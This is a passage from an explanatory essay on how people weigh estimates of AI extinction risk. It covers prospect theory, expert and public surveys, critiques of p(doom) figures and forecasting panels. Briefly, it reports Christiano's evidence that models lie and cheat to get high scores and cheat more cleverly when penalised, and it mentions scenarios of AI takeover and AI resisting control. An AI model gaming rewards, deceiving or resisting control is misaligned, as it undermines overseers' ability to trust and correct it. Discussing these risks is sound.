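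*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) argues that this fear leads people to exaggerate the benefits of precautions and harm themselves by taking too many. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), an earlier review of Slovic's work, concluded that sensible law would follow the statistical evidence rather than ordinary people. But Sunstein thinks officials should give fear some weight, because it is unpleasant in itself and leads people to take wasteful precautions of their own. A rule that calms them may therefore be worth its cost even if the danger is slight.

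### The weighting function

Prospect theory makes a milder claim that doesn't depend on fear. It says that people replace a stated probability with a decision weight, which is usually too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, keep this distortion separate from diminishing sensitivity, which concerns the size of the outcome. In the 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman gave the weight of a loss as

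w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here p is the stated probability, and δ sets how far the weights depart from it. When δ = 1, the weight equals the probability. As δ falls below 1, the curve climbs faster near zero and flattens in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69 for losses.

For a 10% risk, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930. They add up to 1.134, which becomes 1.20 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.204 by 1.20 gives a weight of 0.17, so people treat a 10% risk as if it were 17%. The same steps give weights of about 0.04 for a 1% risk, 0.26 for 20% and 0.45 for 50%.

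On this curve, doubling a stated risk from 10% to 20% raises its weight by only half. The lower and upper quartiles of the AI Impacts survey, 1% and 25%, have weights of 0.04 and 0.29, so a 25-fold difference in stated risk becomes only about a sevenfold difference in weight. Someone who follows this curve would think the experts disagree less than they do, mainly because the low estimates would alarm them more than they should.

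The curve is also steep close to zero, so people especially value removing the last bit of a risk. Sunstein notes that people are much keener to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. Cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to zero would save 82 million lives in expectation, as would cutting it from 10% to 9%. But the first change reduces the weight people give the risk by 0.04, and the second by only about 0.01. Few AI safety proposals could promise to remove the risk altogether, so people might find them less attractive than eliminating a smaller danger.

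### Over-reaction and under-reaction from one theory

The weighting function and the value function together show which feels worse, a certain loss of 820 million lives or a 10% chance of losing all 8.2 billion. One multiplies the weight for 10% by the felt value of 8.2 billion deaths, using the value function from the previous section, and divides by the felt value of 820 million deaths:

0.17 × (8,200,000,000 / 820,000,000)^α = 0.17 × 10^α

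As before, λ cancels out, and so does the size of the world's population. At α = 0.88, the estimate for money, the gamble feels about 1.3 times as bad as the certain loss, so the theory predicts over-reaction. At α = 0.3, close to the estimate for deaths in wars, the gamble feels only 0.34 times as bad, so the theory predicts under-reaction. The two feel equally bad when α is near 0.77.

| Chance that everyone dies | Decision weight | Felt badness relative to a certain loss of the same expected size, α = 0.88 | The same, α = 0.3 |
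|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.025 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Slovic and Sunstein could therefore both cite prospect theory. People overweight small probabilities, but this alone doesn't show that they over-react to small chances of enormous losses, because the curve relating the size of a loss to how bad it seems may more than offset the overweighting. The exponents for this curve from studies of human deaths, 0.32 for wars and 0.22 for drinking water, are both well below 0.77.

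Whether people over-react to extinction also depends on what it is compared with. A 10% risk of extinction has 1.64 million times the expected loss of the hospital software fault, but with the decision weights it feels only about 455,000 times as bad at α = 0.88 and about 44 times as bad at α = 0.3. So even with the exponent from money, 0.88, people would under-react to extinction relative to a small accident, though they would over-react to it relative to a certain loss of 820 million lives. An exponent of about 0.96 would make their reactions to extinction and the hospital fault proportional to the expected losses.

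These calculations take the theory well beyond the money gambles from which Tversky and Kahneman estimated both 0.69 and 0.88. Combining a weight from those gambles with an exponent from judgements about war deaths is another questionable step. The results are best used to show that the theory can give answers in either direction, and the 30% shouldn't be taken literally.

### Where the curve fails

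The formula does badly with very small probabilities. It implies that people should give a risk of one in 100,000 about 24 times the weight of a risk of one in 10 million. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay the same insurance premium, on average, for both, though each participant saw only one of the risks and so couldn't compare them. People in these studies also didn't always overweight small risks. Gary McClelland and colleagues found that people offered insurance against unlikely hazards treated risks below some threshold as zero and would pay little or nothing, but would pay far more than the expected loss for risks above it.

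Ignoring a small risk can be a mistake when it recurs or affects many people. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to a 1% chance of death. Sunstein thinks an individual may be sensible to ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people would be ignoring 400 expected deaths.

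A 10% risk of extinction, taken as a single figure, is far above any threshold below which people ignore risks. But spread evenly over ten years, it is a daily risk of about one in 35,000, which a person could easily dismiss each morning. Someone who puts the total risk at one in 100,000 may also round it to zero, even though the expected loss is 82,000 lives.

The formula also describes people who have read the odds. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared such people with others who learned about a gamble by sampling its outcomes. Those who read the odds chose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Part of the reason is that a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. Someone who samples a gamble ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability,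 and a 90% chance of never seeing one with a 1% probability.

Disaster insurance shows a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Sunstein reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently, and that earthquake cover rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. Most people also know AI from experience, perhaps from hundreds of harmless chatbot conversations, but they know the 10% risk only from a description. If Hertwig's result applies to AI, people who rely on their own experience will underweight the danger, and they can never learn from experience that they were wrong about extinction.

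Strong emotion changes the curve in the other direction. For the $20 penalty, the weights imply payments of about $0.80 at a 1% chance and $18.90 at 99%, close to the actual $1 and $18. The $1 payment is five times the expected loss of 20 cents, although Sunstein calls the cash results consistent with the standard model. For the shock, the weights imply a payment about 24 times as high at 99% as at 1%, but the actual payment was only 1.4 times as high. On a smooth curve through those two shock payments, doubling a 10% risk would raise what people pay by only about 5%. Two points are very little evidence for the shape of a curve, but the weights estimated from money clearly don't fit them.

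A curve this flat would also overturn the earlier calculation. It puts the payment at a 10% chance at more than four-fifths of the payment at 99%, so a very rough weight for a frightening 10% risk is 0.8 rather than 0.17. A 10% chance of extinction would then feel about 1.6 times as bad as the certain loss of 820 million lives, even at α = 0.3. This comparison depends on whether extinction by AI frightens people in the way a shock does. Wiggins thinks it doesn't, because AI brings no frightening picture to mind. If he is right, the shock experiment is a poor guide to AI, and people who cite probability neglect to argue that the public is too afraid have less evidence.

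### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic gave an earlier account of why some dangers frighten people more than others in *Science* in 1987. He and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a range of qualities and found that the qualities fell into two groups. The first, dread, covers dangers that people can't control, that could kill many at once, or that fall on people who never agreed to them. The second, unfamiliarity, covers dangers that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. The public saw hazards that scored high on dread as riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly.

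Extinction by AI should score high on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unfamiliarity. It would kill everyone, few people agreed to run the risk, and even the companies building the technology don't claim to understand it fully. If Slovic is right, the public should rate it as a very serious danger whatever probability experts give. That is hard to reconcile with Wiggins's impression that AI doesn't feel frightening, unless people are judging the chatbots they use rather than the more dangerous AI they have read about.

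Slovic and Sunstein disagree about whether dread is a mistake. Slovic thinks ordinary people have their own kind of rationality, which includes things a count of deaths leaves out, and that experts should respect it. Sunstein grants that people may reasonably care about unusual suffering or about who bears a risk. But he thinks the public fears sharks and nuclear power far more than experts do largely because people aren't thinking about probability.

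Slovic's point has some merit when applied to AI. A person who objects to a 1% risk of death because a company has decided to build something may accept a larger risk from a sport they enjoy. They object to having no say in the matter, which isn't a calculation error. Better statistics wouldn't change their mind, and they would still object if the probability turned out to be lower than the company's own staff think.

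### Experts and the public on AI

The public is more worried about AI than experts are in surveys that ask both groups the same questions. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next ten years. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales, and the researchers converted the ratings to a range from −100% to +100%.

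| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25% | 13% |
| Personal risk | 19% | 35% |
| Benefit | 15% | −5% |
| Overall value | −4% | −20% |

The experts expected more of these developments to happen and were less troubled by them. But the public thought it more likely than the experts did that "AI will destroy humanity" and that AI will escape human control. In their overall view of AI, the public weighted perceived benefits about twice as heavily as perceived risks, and the experts about three times as heavily.

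The public also tended to see risk and benefit as opposites, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two, compared with −0.30 among the experts. If many people answered both questions from a general feeling about AI, as in the experiments on nuclear power that Yudkowsky described, we would expect a strong negative correlation. The correlation doesn't show that the feeling is wrong. The expert sample is also limited, because Brauner and colleagues recruited it partly through their own contacts, most of the experts came from Germany, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

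*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in an American survey of 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms, though the survey is now mainly of historical interest. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and were more eager to slow AI down. They also rated existential disasters, such as the collapse of civilization, as more likely.

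Neither survey is good evidence of probability neglect. Sunstein distinguishes neglect, in which likelihood stops mattering, from the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. The German public rated destruction by AI as more likely than the experts did, which is a disagreement about the probability. The American voters distinguished likelihood from severity, which probability neglect should make harder. Like the experts, they rated existential disasters as much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging. However, people can estimate a likelihood when asked in a survey and still ignore it when deciding how worried to be.

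It's also unclear that the public is wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the voters are alarmist or the experts complacent. Terrorism and similar subjects may have alarmed the voters, but experts who build AI have reasons to play down risks that they may be helping to create. Officials can check fears about Sunstein's usual examples by counting shark attacks and plane crashes, but there is no such count for AI. The experts' own estimates are hardly reassuring either, with a median answer of 10% in the AI Impacts survey.

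### Whether a tenth is a small chance

In the debate over AI, people have used parts of this view more than the whole of it. An essay in New Humanist suggests that our dread of AI may make us worse than what we fear. It credits the investor Peter Thiel with an early warning that fear-driven regulation of AI could do more harm than good, but notes that he has money in AI companies. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) counts superintelligence among the "charismatic" threats, a label suggesting that it attracts attention for reasons other than its likelihood. Within AI, at least, this attention doesn't seem to reduce concern about less dramatic threats, which would be one reason to object to it. In an experiment that the University of Zurich reported in 2025, people stayed alert to AI's present harms after reading apocalyptic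 warnings.

The view is hard to apply to AI mainly because Hubinger's figure of 10% isn't a small probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser start from the premise that most terrible events are very unlikely. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* warns against overspending to remove a risk of 0.001, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure. Hubinger also didn't present extinction as a remote possibility. Axios reports that he also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

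Someone who ignores a probability completely treats the outcome as certain, which exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk a million times but a 10% risk only tenfold. If the true chance were 0.5%, the exaggeration could be 200-fold, and Sunstein's complaint would be much stronger. So anyone who thinks the public is overreacting to AI first has to show that the insiders' figures are far too high, which experiments on electric shocks cannot do.

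Even a lower estimate might not settle the matter. *Big bang, low bar*, an article prompted by the debate over AI, argues that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A chance of extinction of about one in 16 million would match the hospital fault's 500 deaths in expected loss. Someone who thought Hubinger's estimate was a million times too high could still have reason to care more about extinction than about the fault. Sunstein can reply that caring about a risk doesn't justify taking every possible measure to remove it.

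Others think that people with influence over AI fear catastrophe too little. Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, cites Sunstein's work on uncertainty but complains that economists neglect human extinction (Australian Treasury, 2026). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists overconfidence among the biases of a young AI industry full of start-ups. Overconfidence would lead companies to take too little care. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the argument. The public could easily fear AI too much while the industry fears it too little.

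There is also little sign that fear of extinction has produced the costly public demands that Sunstein would predict. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), reports that campaigns centred on existential risk have not led to sustained mobilization. They suggest several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They want the public to mobilize, so they may have set a high standard for success, and they wrote before Coxon's resignation. Still, if the public were over-reacting, it should have been easier to mobilize.

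Sunstein has always allowed that people can fear catastrophe too little as well as too much. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests using vivid reminders to make people protect themselves against disasters they are neglecting, while guarding against pointless precautions. He still worries about excessive precaution when he turns to AI. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he also doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. If nobody does, it makes little sense to accuse the public of neglecting the probability. He had already conceded in 2002 that people who can't assign a probability might do well to focus on the worst case.

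## The view that the probabilities are too weak to act on

If nobody has a basis for choosing between a 10% and a 60% chance of disaster, someone who hears "10%" and carries on as before may not be making a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They reissued the essay in 2026, when p(doom) was in the news, with a preface arguing that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They argue that governments shouldn't use the estimates to set policy because they have no reliable basis, but they don't claim to know that the risk is small.

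### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask to see their evidence. Most percentages people see come from a tested method, so people tend to trust a percentage more than the same claim in words, even when the percentage is a guess. The essay considers three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: counting past cases, calculating from a trusted theory, or relying on personal judgement.

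An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form its reference class. The estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer includes, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to estimate, but Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, could be grouped with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much less like any past event. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

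Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, made a serious attempt to estimate the risk from reference classes anyway, and the results rather support the sceptics. One of his classes is the share of resources that a newly superintelligent species takes over, with humans as the precedent. The estimates range from less than one in ten billion to 50%, depending on whether they are based on land use, biomass or the decline of wildlife. Their weighted average is 5.99% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.0141%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer more than 400-fold. The geometric mean is lower because it multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, which lets tiny estimates pull it down much further.

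Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, people have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions far shakier than those about asteroids, and the predictions don't address loss of control.

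The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to change each other's minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their estimates, even though the organizers paid participants for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

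### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates of rare events. Their calculation compares two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. Showing reliably that the forecaster with the 1% minimum is worse would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So many are needed because the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and luck on the other 99 affects their scores far more than that difference does.

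The figure of a hundred million forecasts depends heavily on the two forecasters predicting different events. If they forecast the same events, luck on the other 99 cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the first rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A bigger exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none of them will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling the exaggeration of rare risks undetectable. Their other objection still holds, because a good record on earthquakes and coups doesn't show that a forecaster understands AI.

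They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. One of the most popular gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind does better to report the higher end. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons for underestimation only in a footnote, where they call them less persuasive and put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. But people who build AI have a motive to play down its risks, as the American survey of voters and experts suggested, so the net bias could be in either direction.

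### What a state owes its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that restricts AI because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the people the restriction harms, and the forecaster has to supply that explanation. They give the example of a ban on open models, which anyone can download and alter. A ban would harm the companies and researchers who use these models, and they couldn't examine the reasoning behind it if they were told only that an expert said 10%.

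This is a good argument against relying on a bare number, but a forecaster can answer it by giving reasons. Paul Christiano, who spoke in September of a "meaningful risk", later gave a series of public lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His evidence included models that lie and cheat to get high scores and sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. A citizen can check whether models behave this way. The evidence supports the claim of "a serious risk" much better than it supports choosing 50% over 20%, but a government could justify many precautions with the weaker claim.

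The liberal principle also protects people who don't want to run the risk. A government that lets companies build superhuman AI relies on the belief that the danger is acceptable. Reasonable people also reject that belief, and they can't opt out of extinction. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who is sceptical of the forecasts herself, similarly complained in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a ban is a state action, unlike a company's product. But states already require makers of aircraft and medicines to show that their products are safe enough before selling them.

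Aryeh Englander raised another objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's blog. He asked how, if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They promise a separate argument for that claim. Without it, their scepticism about the numbers doesn't favour leaving AI alone over restricting it.

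Their argument is also narrower than people who quote it sometimes assume. They question only the use of forecasts in public policy, and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument doesn't excuse someone who privately believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone but feels nothing about it.

### What people use the numbers for

Harford asks what anyone hopes to achieve by exchanging p(doom) figures. Forecasts can be small talk, a bid for attention or a way to build a reputation. They can also be attempts to change what someone does. Harford retells the story of a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France intended to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. Evan Hubinger's "10%" may have been partly intended to change behavior too, as a warning that could still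 be sincere.

Harford's better point is that even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Strategists at a mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Similarly, even if we knew the correct p(doom), we still wouldn't know what kind of failure to prepare for. Harford wonders whether the ritual of swapping estimates starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them.

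Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center tried planning without a p(doom). The computer scientist Stephen Casper explains their "pre-mortem" in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The researchers imagine a terrorist attack, carried out with AI's help, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, and then work out how it probably happened. Casper expects the cause to be an open model, or a closed one whose developer skipped safeguards that already exist. That is useful advice, but choosing this scenario over others still requires judging that it is likely enough to be worth the effort.

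Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who counted herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They respond that this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic. They use the example to argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and officials turn the numbers back into vague fears. Shendruk (2026) makes a popular version of the argument in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, where she calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", though she also misdates Hubinger's decade to 2030.

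Words have the same problem, however, and are harder to check. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people keep track of who is usually right about AI, and that they complement scenarios rather than replace them. Khan's 15% at least showed everyone that she and the experts meant different things by "optimist", which nobody would have noticed if she had only said that the risk was low.

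### Acting on a belief without a frequency

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode about the essay, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should revise their degrees of belief in light of evidence. On this theory, people can assign a probability to an event without a long run of similar cases. A couple deciding whether to marry, for example, act on how confident they are, even though they have never been married to each other before. The accusation is a little unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely accept probabilities for unique events in principle. They object to these particular estimates.

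The Bayesian reply does show that a belief can guide the person who holds it. It doesn't show that anyone else should adopt the belief. A listener who half-trusts a forecaster has to decide how much of the number to accept, and there is a simple way to do it. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the 10% claim is about right, and that otherwise the risk is 0.1%. Her own probability should be

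0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2% + 0.08% ≈ 2.1%.

She is 80% sure that the forecaster is exaggerating a hundredfold, but she still ends up with about a fifth of the original figure and an expected loss of about 170 million lives. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% claim, since she would still be at 2% if her fallback figure were zero. To get down to 0.2%, she would have to give the claim only about a 1% chance of being right. So to dismiss the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that they are almost certainly wrong, not just doubtful.

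Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the one-in-five figure is itself a hunch. They could also question the averaging, since the geometric mean of the same two figures, with the same weights, is only 0.25%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. In the discussion of his paper, readers objected that he was too confident in geometric averaging, and he agreed that there was a reasonable case for simple means.

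For the listener in the example, the simple mean is correct. She has one belief about which of two figures is right, and the rules of probability require her to weight each figure by how likely she thinks it is. Geometric averaging is for combining several people's forecasts, where one extreme estimate might otherwise dominate. Bates also answers a different question in presenting his result. The listener thinks the risk is most likely 0.1%, but the expected loss depends on the mean of 2.1%.

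People who decline to give a probability can still imply one through their choices. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of extinction but cause 1,000 deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines. A government that accepts both facts and refuses the precaution is acting as if the risk were below about one in four million. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that real governments don't know whether the precaution would halve the risk, so refusing might express doubt about that instead. But they also hint at a number. They say that anyone who must use the tournament's estimates should use the superforecasters' lower ones, and that even those may be vast overestimates. Véliz likewise says that the forecasts differ so much because "we are clueless", yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth.

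The exact number may matter less for policy than either side implies. A precaution that is justified at the superforecasters' 0.38% is also justified at 12%, and the commenter who saw little practical difference between 2% and 17% made a similar point. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The estimates matter most for expensive measures, such as halting AI development, which might be justified at 12% but not at 0.38%. A government also most needs a number it can defend when it is considering measures like these.

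### Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about multiplying weak probabilities by enormous losses. For people who count future generations among the victims, preventing extinction becomes the top priority almost regardless of how likely it is. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

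Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007, is a version of Pascal's wager without infinite stakes. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice its value tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If there is one chance in 1,000 that he keeps his word, a 2,000-fold return makes the deal worthwhile on average. Pascal can reply that such a large return is even less likely, but for any probability above zero, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it. Someone who always maximizes expected value can therefore be robbed by anyone who promises a large enough reward.

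Suppose a stranger threatens to kill everyone on Earth unless you give him $5, and you put the chance that he can do it at one in a trillion. The expected loss is 0.0082 lives. If you value a life at more than about $610, you should pay him, and you should also pay anyone else who makes the same threat. If the chance is one in a quadrillion, you should pay only if you value a life at more than about $610,000. The decision therefore depends on which probability is right, and you could not determine that from any evidence.

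The 10% claim is different because the expected loss stays large even if Hubinger's estimate is far too high. The case for taking it seriously also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes, since people routinely insure against ordinary losses much less likely than one in ten. Hubinger can't enlarge the threat to make up for his listeners' doubts, because the population of the world is fixed. Anyone who adds trillions of future people can enlarge the threat this way, and the comparison with Pascal then has some force.

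The view also has some force when applied to what one person can achieve. A donor who thinks her gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction is saving 8.2 lives in expectation. Even if she puts the overall risk at 10%, her one-in-a-billion estimate is as hard to check as the stranger's threat.

### Gowers's eight million lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a more ambitious version of the donor's calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had agreed to advise a new institute founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. A relative reduction of 0.1% in a 10% risk would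 save an expected 820,000 lives.

The 0.1 is a supposition, and Gowers doesn't pretend otherwise. The result changes a great deal with how reliable one thinks it is.

| Chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points | Chance of raising it by 0.1 points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8,200,000 |
| 10% | 0% | 820,000 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 8,200 |
| 10% | 5% | 410,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | −410,000 |

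Doubt about whether the work will succeed weakens the case for it surprisingly little. Even with one chance in a thousand of success, the expected number of lives saved is 8,200, more than most institutes can hope to save. Doubt about whether the work will help or harm is much more serious, because it can cancel or reverse the expected benefit. A mathematical institute seems unlikely to make extinction more probable, although safety research could conceivably help companies build dangerous systems sooner. The possibility of harm is central to the dispute over restrictions on AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to backfire.

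The plausibility of a 0.1-point reduction also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If the risk is 10%, the reduction is a hundredth of the danger, which a good research programme might achieve. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is more than a quarter of the danger, and if the risk is below 0.1%, nobody can reduce it by that much. A further difficulty, raised by a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that the risk from an asteroid assumes people do nothing, whereas AI companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear what level of risk the institute's 0.1 points would be subtracted from.

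### Forecasts that someone can check

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the panels described below. They would like more forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, as long as the question matches something important. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure, but only because the question defines intelligence by exam performance, which they think shows little about AI's real-world effects.

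The AI forecasting panel that Harford described, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), is the most ambitious attempt to connect extinction forecasts to things people can observe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic each estimate the chance of various disasters, and AIRO reports the median. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search the web and give a short rationale with their sources. They repeat this every week.

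The institute also questions human experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Human experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
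| Human experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as under 5%, but the launch post has 6%. The weekly updates may explain the difference. The models' estimates are higher than the human experts', but they vary widely, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

AIRO also covers smaller losses, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and Harford reports that its scale starts at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. These events could happen soon enough to show how accurate the forecasters are. The human survey has a similar question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The public was much less worried than the experts on this question, the opposite of what the German and American surveys found. The experts also gave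 a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Combined with their 62% estimate, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by then.

Success with small losses may be weak evidence about extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths so far to show a trend. Even if there were a trend, it would probably imply a minute chance of extinction, and it would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about. A billion-pound AI-assisted fraud isn't a small version of an AI takeover. Counting money and deaths on the same scale makes smaller events easier to observe but less informative about the largest ones.

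It's also uncertain how well AI models forecast. The institute says one model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against such claims when they rest on questions whose answers were already known, because a model may have seen the answers. It also reports that professionals beat bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although chance could explain one of those results. These contests are old by the standards of AI. A more lasting concern is that AIRO's models can read the same published estimates of doom as everyone else, so their agreement with people may not be independent evidence.

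Another approach is to look for early events that ought to change someone's estimate. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about such events. If a forecaster says in advance that a certain event would double her p(doom), other people can check whether it happens and whether she revises her estimate, though this wouldn't validate the original number.

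### Why experts disagree

The wide spread of estimates is a reason to doubt them, but how strong a reason depends on why they differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a tool without its own goals, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, advanced AI is more like an agent that will come to protect itself and resist control. People who leaned towards the tool view tended to think others overstate catastrophic risk.

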